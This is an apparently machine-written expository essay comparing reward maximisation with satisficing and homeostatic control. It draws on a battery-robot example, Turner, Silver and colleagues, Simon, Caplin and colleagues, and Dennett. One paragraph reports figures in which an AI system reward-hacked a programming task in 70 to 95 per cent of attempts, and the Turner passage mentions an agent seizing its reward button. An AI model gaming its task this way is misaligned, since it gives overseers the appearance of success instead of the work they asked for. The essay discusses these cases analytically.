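# Satisficing and homeostatic control as alternatives to maximising return

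## What maximising return means, and what else an agent could do

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns how to act from numerical feedback on its actions. It is usually described as trying to collect as much of this feedback as it can over time. Satisficing and homeostatic control are two ways of pursuing a goal that seem to work differently. Satisficing, an idea the economist Herbert Simon set out in the 1950s, means accepting an option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. Homeostasis means keeping internal variables, such as energy or a mammal's body temperature, within a range despite disturbances.

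Researchers disagree about whether satisficing and homeostatic control are real alternatives to maximising return. Even a thermostat, which looks nothing like a system pursuing the highest possible score, can be described as minimising the gap between the room's temperature and its setting, and minimising a gap is the same as maximising its negative. The answer depends largely on what "maximising" means, which a small example helps to clarify.

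### The battery robot

Suppose a warehouse robot has to move crates while keeping its battery between 40 and 80 per cent. The part that makes decisions is the *agent*, and everything else, including the motors and the battery, is the *environment*. At each time step, the agent receives the *state*, which here is just the battery's charge in tens of per cent, and picks an *action*. The two actions are *work*, which delivers one crate and drains the battery by 10 percentage points, and *charge*, which delivers nothing and adds 10 points. The robot can charge at any level, but it cannot work at 10 per cent because its motors cut out.

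After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that the designer decides how to calculate. Let it be 1 for each crate, less 5 whenever a step leaves the battery outside the 40–80 range. A *policy* is the rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, for instance "charge at 40, otherwise work". The *return* is the sum of the rewards the agent collects from some moment on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

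Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9 a crate delivered at the next step counts as 1, a crate one step later as 0.9, and a crate one step after that as 0.81. Since chance usually affects what happens, the quantity to maximise is the *expected* discounted return, the average over everything that might follow if the agent keeps to a policy π:

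E[ Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … | π ]

To turn this into a rule for choosing, write q\*(s, a) for the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the best possible policy afterwards. A maximiser then picks the action with the highest value:

π(s) = argmaxₐ q\*(s, a)

At 40 per cent, with γ = 0.9, charging has a value of about 4.74 and working about −0.16, so the robot charges. Repeating the calculation at every level in the range gives the whole policy, which is to work at any charge above 40 and to charge at 40. A robot that starts at 80 works its way down to 40 and then alternates between 40 and 50 indefinitely. This results from discounting, as no term in the reward favours the bottom of the range. A crate now is worth more than a crate later, and the robot gains nothing by storing more charge than it needs for the next crate.

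An engineer could instead fit a switch that makes the robot start charging when its battery falls to 40 and return to work when it reaches 80. Starting at 40, the switch earns a discounted return of about 3.96, against the maximiser's 4.74, because its deliveries come later. In the long run, both robots deliver one crate every two steps. Average reward per step is also a standard objective, and under it no controller could do better than the switch, since every crate requires one step of charging.

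### Three claims about maximising

Someone who says that an agent maximises return may mean any of these:

- The agent computes a maximum each time it chooses.
- A training process that maximises something produced the agent.
- An observer can describe the agent's behaviour as maximising something.

The robot can compute maxima and still do badly by the reward its designer wrote down, though people often treat computing a maximum and earning a high return as the same thing. Suppose the designer types the reward and the battery's behaviour into a planning program, and the robot calculates both action values before every step. It then computes a maximum without any training. If its gauge reads 10 points too high, it still computes maxima exactly as before, but the real charge ends up swinging between 30 and 40, and every second step brings a reward of −4.

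The engineer's switch is the opposite case. It compares no options and was never trained, yet its behaviour maximises average reward per step. The same behaviour does not maximise discounted return. So whether an observer can call the switch a maximiser depends partly on which quantity the observer picks. An observer who is free to pick any quantity can always find one that the switch maximises, such as a score that gives 1 point for doing whatever the switch does and 0 for anything else.

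In a *policy-gradient* method, a neural network starts out choosing more or less at random, and the training algorithm repeatedly adjusts it so that actions which led to higher returns become more probable. The finished network takes in the battery's charge and outputs a probability for each action, and it needs no estimate of return to do so. Although training pushed expected return upwards, the resulting network may be little more than a learned version of the switch.

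Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against treating reward as a trained agent's goal. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward, and argues that reinforcement learning does not in general produce one. If a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin, the training strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so. Those computations are about rubbish, and they give the robot no particular reason to seize the button. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected organisms for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of their genes they and their relatives pass on) but did not produce organisms that pursue it.

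This argument has limits, some of which Turner states. In *value iteration*, an algorithm that keeps a table of how good each state is, the value of a highly rewarding state spreads step by step to the states that lead to it. The agent then acts on the highest estimate, so in this case the reward does determine what the agent pursues. In a note added in 2023, Turner restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn without a built-in model of the environment. Even for these methods, the argument shows only that training to maximise reward *need not* produce an agent that computes maxima. A large enough network might learn to search internally for whatever earns the most reward, because searching this way would also earn reward.

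Evidence from language models does not settle whether an agent pursues the score itself or uses shortcuts that happened to be rewarded in training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives figures for a programming task on which an AI system could score well by means the task's designer did not intend. The system did so in 80 per cent of attempts. The rate was 95 per cent with an added instruction to use only methods the designer probably intended, and 70 per cent with a plain request not to "reward hack". Either kind of agent could produce these rates, so the rates alone do not show which kind the system is.

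### "Reward is enough"

Silver, Singh and two colleagues, all then at the AI company DeepMind, put forward the most ambitious version of the maximising view in *Reward is enough* (2021). They hypothesised that perception, language, planning and the other abilities people count as intelligence all serve the single goal of getting the agent as much reward as possible.

Silver and colleagues reason that pursuing a single goal in a demanding world can require many abilities. A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to cache them, remember the caches and bluff other squirrels about where they are. It doesn't need separate goals for perception, memory and social skill, because it would go hungry without those abilities. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would likewise need to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, remember where things go,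 and have enough social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess. Silver and colleagues suspect that the choice of reward may not matter much. A reward of 1 for every round pebble collected could in principle lead an agent to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help and found a pebble-collecting corporation. They include battery life among the single goals that might be enough for general intelligence, given a rich enough stream of experience.

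Silver and colleagues propose that abilities arise in the service of one simple, practical goal, without the reward being designed to produce them. This is a stronger claim than that a reward can encode any behaviour if someone chooses it for that purpose, which they grant. They also distinguish their hypothesis from the older "reward hypothesis", which holds that rewards can represent all goals. Their hypothesis leaves open what goes on inside the agent. As for how to build one, they further conjecture that powerful agents that learn by trial and error to maximise reward will, in rich environments, become generally intelligent.

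"Reward is enough" cites AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as its main evidence. AlphaZero's reward was 0 until the last move of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From that reward alone, it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier Go researchers had treated as separate problems. The paper also cites agents that learned Atari games and robotic grasping. It concedes that all of these settings are far narrower than the natural world, and it offers no guarantee about how much experience learning would take.

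If the hypothesis in *Reward is Enough* is right, maximising reward is sufficient for intelligence, but agents that work by other means might also become intelligent. The paper's squirrel is correctly described as maximising reward, but its reward is satiation, so its need can be met. Once the squirrel is full, more food does nothing for its hunger today, though a cache may help tomorrow. Lecture slides from McGill University, also titled *Reward is Enough*, offer a looser slogan, "Interaction + Goals are enough", and a goal in that sense need not be a quantity to maximise.

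Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects to the kitchen robot example because a robot could maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, pets, children and parents. To prevent this, a designer has to add constraints, and the more the robot can do, the more constraints it needs. Glukhov accepts that these can go into the reward, but an intelligent human has to put them there and check them again each time the household gets a new pet or child. The robot cannot learn by trial and error that it must not kill. Real tasks also have several conflicting objectives, and how to trade them off is usually decided outside the agent.

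The battery robot has this problem on a small scale. The designer chose the penalty of 5 for leaving the range. If it is cut to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the policy with the highest return is to drain the battery to 10 per cent and then hover between 10 and 20 permanently. Starting from 40, that earns about 5.16, against 4.74 for staying in the range. The robot maximises return correctly in both cases, and only the size of the penalty keeps the battery where the designer wanted it. A hard rule, "never work at 40 or below", would also keep it there, with no penalty to tune, though the designer would still have to choose the rule.

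*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes a related assumption, that the reward should be a single number. Silver and colleagues, whom the paper criticises, argue that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and they treat methods that keep objectives separate as solutions to special cases. The paper denies that the single-number approach should take priority over these methods.

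Glukhov's objection seems strong against the idea that a simple reward will produce the behaviour people want. It is weaker against the hypothesis as Silver and colleagues state it, which concerns abilities. A robot that eliminated every source of mess in a house, against the wishes of the people living there, would need a good deal of perception, planning and social intelligence. Glukhov also makes arguments about evolution, language and economic behaviour. In a closing list of open questions, Glukhov suggests that a shift from optimisation towards robustness and a "good enough" but stable level of performance may be justified in changing environments.

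### Other ways to run the robot

A satisficing robot would have an *aspiration level*, the standard an option must meet before the robot accepts it. For example, an action might have to keep the battery in range and allow a delivery within two steps. With the battery at 60 per cent, both working and charging meet this standard, so the robot would take whichever it checked first, without checking the other.

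A homeostatic robot would measure its charge and act to bring it back towards a *set point*, say 60 per cent, whenever the charge drifted. The set point differs from the *viable range*, the charge levels at which the robot can keep working. This robot's viable range extends well below 40 per cent, since the motors cut out only at 10.

*Bounded rationality* is decision-making under limits of time, information and computing power. Satisficing is one form of it. In another, which Silver and colleagues mention among the work they build on, the agent still optimises, but over programs instead of individual actions. It should run whichever program best achieves its goals, given how long the program takes to run and how large it may be.

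*Global gradient training* changes every parameter of a neural network in the direction that improves one overall objective. It usually uses backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards from the network's output to find how a small change in each parameter would affect that objective. A *local learning rule* changes a connection using only signals available there, such as the activity of the two units it joins and sometimes one signal broadcast to the whole network.

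## Simon's satisficing: stopping at good enough

Economists in the 1950s usually modelled people as knowing the available options, being able to calculate what each would lead to, and choosing the one that ranks highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence that people make these calculations, or could make them, in real choices of any complexity. The paper describes a much less demanding procedure. Simon based it on common experience and left open how often people follow it.

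### The 1955 model

The procedure starts by dividing outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, with pay-offs of 1 and 0. Simon's main example is someone selling a house, who might treat any offer of at least $15,000 as satisfactory and anything lower as unsatisfactory. The boundary, $15,000 in this case, is the aspiration level. Psychologists already used the term, and Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon’s Silent Revolution*, traces Simon's use of it to Kurt Lewin and others.

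Next, the chooser looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, however likely each one is. The chooser therefore doesn't need a probability and a value for every outcome, as someone maximising expected value would. The drawback is that one bad outcome rules an option out, even if that outcome is very unlikely.

People often examine options one after another, so Simon added that the chooser takes the first option that is good enough. A chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without checking for another. Simon also applied this approach to two positions from the middle of a chess game. Eight moves by each player allow roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations. He estimated that a player would need to examine fewer than 100 lines in each position if they looked only for a line that led to a clearly won position and dropped a move once some reply spoiled it.

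With a fixed standard, the chooser might find nothing acceptable, or might settle for something mediocre when better options were plentiful. Simon therefore let the aspiration level rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. He called this a "vague principle" and said it could be defined formally in several ways. The chooser can also respond to failure by widening the search, since people usually consider only some of the options that exist. In Simon's terms, a more persistent organism relies more on widening its search and less on lowering its standard. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) builds both adjustments into an algorithm that models how managers search.

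The same procedure works for someone who cares about several things at once. A job has a salary, a climate and a certain prestige, and a maximiser needs some exchange rate between them before it can say which job is best. Simon's chooser sets a minimum kᵢ for each feature and accepts a job if its value Vᵢ on that feature is high enough every time:

Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i

This avoids the exchange rate, but it gives no way to rank two jobs that both pass. It also rejects a job that falls just short on climate, even if the salary is enormous.

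### The organism in the maze

Simon's sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), asks how much an organism's surroundings can make up for its limited abilities. It imagines a simple organism whose only goal is to eat. As *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains* describes it, the organism can store only so much energy, explores when it needs food, and rests once it has enough. One version of its world is a maze of branching paths, with food at some of the branch points. Four quantities determine its chances:

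- p is the fraction of points that have food.
- d is the number of paths leading on from each point.
- v is how many moves ahead the organism can see.
- H is how many moves it can make between meals before it starves.

At the limit of its vision, the organism sees dᵛ points, and each move brings dᵛ new ones into view. Food that it spots v moves away takes v moves to reach, so it has to spot some within H − v moves. It starves only if all (H − v)dᵛ points that come into view during that time are empty. If food lies at random points, the chance of this is:

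P(starve) = (1 − p)^((H − v)dᵛ)

Suppose one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead from each point, and H − v is 100. An organism that sees two moves ahead inspects 10,000 points, and its chance of starving is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.37. One that sees three moves ahead inspects 100,000 points, and its chance of starving is about 0.000045.

These are the risks for a single meal. The organism that sees two moves ahead has about a 1 per cent chance of getting through ten meals in a row, while the one that sees three moves ahead has about a 96 per cent chance of getting through a thousand. Doubling the amount of food would help the first organism much less than seeing one move further, since it would only cut the risk per meal from 0.37 to 0.14.

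Neither organism compares routes or plans a tour of the maze. Each wanders until it sees food, goes there and eats. Simon wrote that such an organism has "neither the senses nor the wits" to find an optimal path. It can survive in this maze without one if it sees three moves ahead, but the same rule would probably kill it in a maze with a tenth of the food.

The organism that sees three moves ahead also has time to spare. It can make 103 moves before starving, and because food comes into view on about one move in ten, it needs around 14 on average to find and reach a meal. It can spend the rest on other needs. Suppose it also needs water. With a separate store and threshold for each need, it can look for whichever is running low. If both are low, it can compare how many moves it has left before each runs out, without deciding how much water a unit of food is worth. In the 1956 paper, Simon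 describes the aim as "satisfaction at some specified level of all of its needs" (quoted in Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?*, 2017).

This works because the organism has plenty of time to meet its needs. If food and water lay in opposite directions and it could reach only one in time, the thresholds alone would not determine which to choose.

Simon later compared this kind of behaviour to evolution. In a passage from his autobiography, reproduced in Collins's *Simon's Models of My Life*, Simon wrote that natural selection "postulates satisficing, not optimizing", since survivors only have to be fit enough. But he explained "fit enough" as fitter than the competitors that lose out. That standard rises whenever the competitors improve, so evolution seems a weak example of stopping at a fixed level.

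### The search-cost objection

Many economists accept that people stop early but deny that this is an alternative to maximising. Looking at another option takes time and effort, and a maximiser that takes this into account will also stop before it has seen everything. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1961 account, a buyer should keep asking sellers for prices until the expected saving from one more no longer covers the cost of asking. Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* similarly describes satisficing as using rules of thumb to save on gathering information and thinking. Callebaut, who rejects this reading, borrows the political scientist Jonathan Bendor's summary of it as a "hallway syllogism", whose conclusion is that bounded rationality is "just a minor tweak" on the theory of optimal search.

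The house sale shows why the objection is serious. A seller who would accept $16,000 would surely rather have $25,000, and a rule that treats both as equally satisfactory seems to ignore that preference. One of Simon's answers was that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. But the seller still has to choose an acceptance price, and Simon showed in an appendix to the 1955 paper that maximisation can determine it. The best acceptance price for today is what the seller can expect to get by refusing today's offer and setting the best acceptance prices from tomorrow on.

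Suppose someone selling a house gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and has to take whatever comes on the third day. The third day's offer averages $15,000, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above that. A seller who still has the house at the start of the second day will then get $16,250 on average, so on the first day the seller should accept anything above $16,250. A seller who follows this plan gets $16,953 on average.

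A seller who holds out for $15,000 on both of the first two days averages $16,875, only $78 less than the optimum. Holding out for $19,000 on those days averages $15,855. So a satisficer can come very close to the optimum, but only with a sensible aspiration level, which here comes from an optimising calculation.

Simon replied that a seller with an acceptance price only has to compare each offer with it, but calculating the best price requires "virtually complete information" about the offers that might arrive on every later day. A seller without this information can start with a high price, watch what comes in and adjust. Simon accepted that it would make sense to speak of an optimal amount of persistence if people knew the costs of searching and how to weigh their different aims against each other. His central claim was that in general they don't know these things. He made the same point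 in his 1978 Nobel lecture against Stigler, whose buyer would have to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation already too complicated for full optimisation.

Satisficing and optimal search can also lead to different choices. If the searcher knows the distribution of offers, each look costs the same and earlier offers stay open, the best policy is to stop at a fixed level. But suppose a seller doesn't know whether the market is poor or rich. In a poor market every buyer offers $10,000. In a rich one, half offer $12,000 and half offer $20,000. Waiting for another buyer costs $1,000. The seller should accept $10,000, because it shows that the market is poor, but should keep waiting after an offer of $12,000, because it shows that the market is rich. No single aspiration level would produce both decisions, since any level low enough to accept $10,000 would also accept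 $12,000.

### How people search in an experiment

It is hard to tell from someone's choices whether they are satisficing. Suppose a diner always considers restaurants A, B and C in that order and finds all of them acceptable. The diner picks A when all three are open and B when A is closed, as would someone who prefers A to B and B to C. If the order can change from one occasion to the next, satisficing is compatible with any set of choices, since whatever the diner picked might have been the first acceptable restaurant considered. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, a test therefore needs richer data, such as a record of how a person's choice changes while they think. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, worked out what such a record should look like if people examine options in sequence and stop at the first one that meets a fixed standard.

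Caplin, Dean and Martin then ran the experiment with students at New York University in *Search and Satisficing* (2011). Each option was an amount of money written out in words as a string of additions and subtractions. A screen showed 10, 20 or 40 options, with either three or seven operations in each. The students knew how the values were distributed. Most were small, with an average of about $4 and a maximum of $35. In the ordinary version of the task, 22 students made 657 choices without a time limit. They missed the best option almost 38 per cent of the time, which lost them an average of $3.12 a round.

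In the version designed to reveal how people search, 76 students could change their selection at any point during a two-minute round. A computer picked a random moment, revealed only afterwards, and only the selection at that moment counted, so students had a reason to keep their best find selected throughout. If they were working through the options one by one, each new selection should have been worth more than the last. For almost 70 per cent of the students, more than nine in ten selections fitted this pattern. For 68 of the 76, the fit was clearly better than random switching would produce.

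Caplin and colleagues used these 68 students' decisions to estimate a stopping level for each kind of screen. A decision fitted the level if the student kept searching when their current selection was worth less than that level, or stopped when it was worth more. Random decisions would fit about half the time.

| Options | Operations in each | Rounds in which students missed the best option | Estimated stopping level | Decisions that fitted the level |
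|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% | $9.54 | 90% |
| 10 | 7 | 47% | $6.36 | 81% |
| 20 | 3 | 26% | $11.18 | 87% |
| 20 | 7 | 59% | $9.95 | 78% |
| 40 | 3 | 38% | $15.54 | 82% |
| 40 | 7 | 81% | $10.84 | 78% |

The students accepted less when the sums were harder and held out for more when there were more options. Caplin and colleagues considered two other explanations. If students had searched for a fixed time and then taken the best option they had seen, those who found a large amount early would have kept searching, but they stopped quickly. If students had examined every option and only made arithmetic mistakes, the mistakes would have had to be implausibly large, and students would have switched to worse options more often than they did.

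This is good evidence that people stop at a level. Whether the level is an optimal one is a separate question, which Caplin and colleagues approached with a model of a searcher who pays a mental cost for each option examined. In the ordinary version of the task, the searcher's best policy is to stop at the level u that satisfies:

E[max(z − u, 0)] = κ/q

Here z is the value of the next option, κ is the cost of one attempt to work out that value, and q is the chance that the attempt succeeds. The left-hand side is the expected gain from one more option, and the right-hand side is its expected cost. Neither side includes the number of options on the screen, so the level should be the same for 10 options as for 40.

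For three-operation sums in the ordinary version, the students' estimated level was $10.05 with 10 options and $16.38 with 40. If the students valued every dollar equally, the formula implies a cost of about 32 cents per option with 10 options and 6 cents with 40, although the sums were equally hard. A more complicated cost function might explain this difference, for instance if people get faster as they work through a long list.

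The model also implies that the stopping level should fall during a round of the two-minute version, because the longer a student searches, the more likely it is that the random moment has already passed. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that it did. They suggest that the students may have been using a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings, as Simon proposed, instead of adapting their search precisely to each one.

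The evidence is limited because the subjects were all undergraduates, and the analysis assumed that everyone facing the same kind of screen had the same level apart from random variation. A few students fitted it very badly. A record of everything a person looks at would allow a stricter test because, as Dean (2017) points out in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, a satisficer should always choose the last option examined, unless they have looked at all of them.

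### Calculating how much to calculate

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths gave a more general version of the search-cost objection in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). They apply to the human mind the idea of optimising over programs instead of individual actions. Out of the procedures *h* that the brain can run, the best one is:

h\* = argmaxₕ ( E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of running h] )

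Making a decision takes time and mental effort. For example, people who estimate a number by starting from a suggested figure and adjusting it usually adjust too little. Each further adjustment takes time and improves the estimate by less than the one before, so stopping early could be the best policy for someone whose time is valuable. Satisficing would then be rational wherever it best balances the quality of the result against the time and effort spent.

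A common reply is that finding the best procedure requires a further calculation, which itself takes time and effort. Someone looking for a flat might try to work out the ideal length of the search, but they would first have to work out how long to spend on that calculation, and so on without end. At some point they have to stop calculating without having shown that this is the best place to stop. The economist John Conlisk discussed this regress in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), and the philosopher Daniel Dennett took up the related problem of when to stop deliberating about a moral decision.

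The regress is a good argument against the idea that an agent computes the optimal amount of thinking every time it chooses. It is much weaker against Lieder and Griffiths, because in their approach the researcher, not the agent, solves the equation, and assumes that evolution and learning have brought the mind close to the answer. Resource rationality is therefore a claim about what shaped the agent's procedures, or about how an observer can describe them, and an agent could satisfice at every choice without contradicting it.

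Measuring the costs is the harder problem for this view. A researcher who chooses them after seeing the behaviour can make almost any behaviour look optimal, as the observer of the battery robot's switch could. The theory is more informative when the researcher fixes the costs in advance and uses them to predict something new, as Caplin and colleagues did in predicting that the stopping level would fall during a round.

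### Simple rules and scarce data

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects to the search-cost reading for a different reason. In *Embodied Heuristics* he argues that Simon never meant bounded rationality as optimisation under constraints. Simon wanted to know how people decide under uncertainty, when they lack the information that the standard theory of rational choice requires. Gigerenzer and his colleagues have also argued that simple rules can do better than complicated ones in these conditions, even if thinking takes no time or effort.

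Their best-known rule is "take-the-best". Someone guessing which of two cities is larger, for example, first checks the most reliable clue, such as whether one of them is a national capital. If that clue separates the cities, they stop and answer; otherwise they go on to the next. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) compared this rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on 20 real-world prediction problems. On the data used to fit it, regression got 77 per cent of answers right, and take-the-best got 75 per cent. On new data, take-the-best got 71 per cent right and regression got 68 per cent. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues per decision, while regression used 7.7.

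Companies face a similar problem when they try to predict which past customers will buy again. Many managers use a simple cut-off and assume that a customer who has bought nothing for some months is gone. Wübben and von Wangenheim (2008) tested this against a statistical model of customer behaviour. The cut-off was right for 83 per cent of a clothing retailer's customers, and the model for 75 per cent. For an airline's customers, the figures were 77 per cent for the cut-off and 74 per cent for the model. The two did equally well for an online music shop.

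The usual explanation starts with two kinds of prediction error. A rule may be too simple to capture the real pattern, which statisticians call *bias*, or so flexible that its predictions depend heavily on accidents in the sample, which they call *variance*. With few data, a flexible method such as regression can add more error through variance than it removes by reducing bias. In that case, even a person with unlimited time would do better with the simple rule than with regression, so saving time and effort cannot be the whole reason for using it.

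These results support simple rules in general more than satisficing in particular. Take-the-best stops looking for clues early, but it has no aspiration level for the option it picks. An optimiser could also do better than regression. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) proved that take-the-best is equivalent to a limiting case of Bayesian inference, which uses data to update prior assumptions. In that limit the prior assumptions are infinitely strong, and gradually weakening them leads to ordinary regression at the other extreme. In all their simulations, methods between the two extremes predicted better than either, which suggests that it is better to give weak evidence less weight than to ignore it.

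## Dennett's case for good-enough routines

In *The Moral First Aid Manual*, Daniel Dennett (1986) argues that everyone who has to act in time faces some version of the regress about how long to deliberate, and that real agents get past it by stopping at a more or less arbitrary point. He argues this first for moral decisions, then extends it to all decisions. The view can be called the *sufficing principle*, though Dennett's own word is "satisficing".

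The lecture starts from an old objection to utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. The objection is that nobody has time to work out which action that is before acting. John Stuart Mill replied in 1861 that sailors have no time for astronomy either, so they take the Nautical Almanac, a book of tables that astronomers have already calculated. He argued that people likewise start out in life with most of the common moral questions settled. A close counterpart in reinforcement learning is an agent whose maximising is done during training, so that it only has to apply the resulting policy when it acts.

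Dennett replies that nobody has ever done the moral calculations. Astronomers derived the almanac from a theory, but people arrived at their everyday moral rules by guesswork. He also doubts that anyone could do the calculations, because the effects of an action have no natural end, whereas a chess program can work backwards from checkmate. Seven years after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, he wrote, it was still unclear whether it had been good or bad overall.

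Dennett accepts that effects become calculable if someone sets an arbitrary limit on which ones count. A discount rate chosen by the designer is one such limit. At γ = 0.9, an effect 50 steps away counts for about half a per cent as much as the same effect now. Discounting makes the sum manageable, but it doesn't establish whether distant effects deserve so little weight.

### The fellowship with 250,000 applicants

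In Dennett's main example, a philosophy department has agreed to award a twelve-year fellowship to the most promising graduate student in the country. It receives 250,000 valid applications, each with a long dossier. Every applicant has a right to equal consideration, but evaluating them all by the deadline would stop the department from teaching and use up the money for the award.

When Dennett put this problem to colleagues, they tended to arrive at much the same solution. The department first rejects applicants on a few criteria that are quick to check, such as their grades, how many philosophy courses they have taken, or whether their dossier is suspiciously light or heavy. It then holds a lottery among the rest to get 50 or 100 finalists, and a committee reads those dossiers carefully and votes. Dennett picks out five features of this procedure:

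- The department cannot consider everything, even though it already has all the information it needs.
- It relies on crude rules to cut down the field. Grades are a poor guide to promise, though probably a better one than the weight of a dossier.
- It gives up control of part of the task to chance, but remains responsible for the result.
- It repairs the result to some degree, by looking closely at whatever the lottery produces.
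- It can always second-guess itself afterwards. Some of the losers could probably convince a jury that they were better than the winner, but the department has to let the result stand and get on with other things.

Suppose the department skips the first cut, draws 100 finalists at random, and has a committee that always recognises the best of them. The best applicant overall has a 1 in 2,500 chance of reaching the final. But there is a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one finalist comes from the top 5 per cent of applicants, and a 63 per cent chance that at least one comes from the top 1 per cent. If a crude first cut increased that top 1 per cent's share of the pool to 3 per cent, the chance of drawing at least one of them would rise from 63 to 95 per cent.

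Dennett calls the procedure an instance of Simon's satisficing, but it has no aspiration level. The committee picks the best finalist rather than the first who is good enough, so it maximises over 100 options instead of 250,000. Dennett's use of "satisficing" is therefore broad enough to cover a chess program that ignores most moves and chooses the best of the others. His example adds to Simon's model a description of how most options drop out before anyone compares them.

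### Is every decision like this?

Dennett finds the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales. At the meeting about the fellowship, people have more suggestions than they can discuss in two hours, so the chair ignores some of them. A free-for-all follows, in which loudness may matter as much as content. The chair then picks a few points for proper debate, the department votes, and those who disagree eventually stop objecting. Someone at the meeting deciding whether to speak goes through a similar process in their own head. Introspection can't reach below that level, but Dennett sees similarities in computer models of perception and language comprehension. He extends the pattern to natural selection, which "settled for" the designs of humans and other organisms, and concludes that satisficing is the basic structure of all real decision-making.

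This is a very general conclusion to draw from an invented example, some introspection and a resemblance to computer models. Dennett calls his explorations informal and says the work would need experiments by psychologists. The comparison with natural selection is particularly loose, because selection has no deadline and no second thoughts to suppress.

The battery robot is an apparent counterexample, since it can calculate the exact value of both actions at every level of charge and pick the higher one. But it can do this only because its designer has already reduced a warehouse to one number and two actions, without comparing every other way of describing a warehouse. This suggests a weaker claim that is easier to defend, that an agent can maximise return, but only within a simplified problem that was produced by something other than an exhaustive comparison.

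The sufficing principle is also compatible with learning from reward. Dennett (1974) had argued that any adequate explanation of behaviour must include some version of the Law of Effect, the idea that animals tend to repeat actions that bring a reward. An agent could learn its routines this way and then run them without comparing alternatives.

### Conversation-stoppers

A department needs colleagues who raise the right considerations quickly and a way to stop them talking, and Dennett thinks a single person needs the equivalent of both. But a reflective colleague can question any rule for ending the discussion, and then any further rule that forbids such questions. More reasons won't end this regress. Something has to stop it without a complete justification, while still sounding like a reason to intelligent people.

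Dennett calls considerations that end deliberation "conversation-stoppers". His examples include "But that would be murder" and "But that would be to break a promise". They don't always produce the best result, and their justifications wouldn't survive unlimited scrutiny. They are useful because people usually accept them and move on, and because having rules works to some extent, while having none doesn't work at all. Dennett doesn't want any of them to be permanently beyond question, so he expects temporary balances between reflection and dogma instead of one stable solution. He also concedes that stoppers may depend on rhetoric and other only partly rational persuasion. A society that relied on them might not be able to explain openly how its morality worked.

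Dennett takes another argument for stopping early from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people sit alone, each facing a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. Obviously nobody should press, but a clever player may notice that someone else might have doubts, and that the others will have noticed this too, and pressing then starts to look safer. Dennett thinks the example shows the appeal of a little unquestioning dogmatism.

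The example seems weaker than Dennett suggests. If each of the other 19 players has a 1 per cent chance of pressing, holding back is still worth about $826 on average. Pressing is better only if that chance is above about 11 per cent. Players who only want to maximise their expected winnings, and who trust each other to do this calculation, do not need dogma. Dogma would help players who panic halfway through, or who expect the others to.

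Dennett used the colleagues inside one person's head as a metaphor in his 1986 lecture, but he later took internal competition more literally. In Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), he wrote that brain cells must compete for energy and raw materials, whereas most other cells in the body probably just do their jobs. Commenters in the online discussion *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc* disagreed about whether this explains anything. One compared neurons to a data structure whose branches even out because each step obeys a local constraint, although no part of it has evenness as a goal.

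Dennett (2018), in *Comment on Spurrett*, also accepts that an animal's possible actions have to compete at some functional bottleneck. He leaves open whether this requires a "common currency" that represents all of the animal's preferences. A brain that scored every candidate action on one scale and chose the highest would be maximising something, though not necessarily expected return.

### What a robot can leave out

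Dennett had worked out the engineering side of the argument two years before the lecture, in a talk called "A Route to Intelligence: Oversimplify and Self-monitor". It appeared in print in 2022 and then in Slovak, as *Cesta k inteligencii* (2024). In the talk, Dennett asks how to design a robot that makes reliable, though not perfect, decisions in the time available. Such a robot cannot keep track of everything, so its designer has to sort the contents of its world in advance.

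The robot treats some things as fixed. Human vision, for instance, seems to assume that moving things consist of rigid parts, as arms and wrists do, which makes their movements much quicker to predict. The assumption takes up no memory, and the system never checks it. The system works well when the assumption is true but has no provision for when it is false.

The robot ignores other things because they make no difference to its welfare. A bird that catches insects in flight has to follow each one separately, but an anteater can treat a swarm of ants as a quantity of food and swallow some of it. How much detail an animal needs depends partly on its body. A bird with a wider beak can catch an insect despite larger errors about where it is.

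Of the things that change and matter, the robot tracks those it can predict with reasonable effort, such as its food supply. It treats the others as random and keeps several possibilities open. When deliberation ends in a tie, or the question is too complicated, Dennett recommends the equivalent of tossing a coin, because moving at all is often more important than moving in the right direction.

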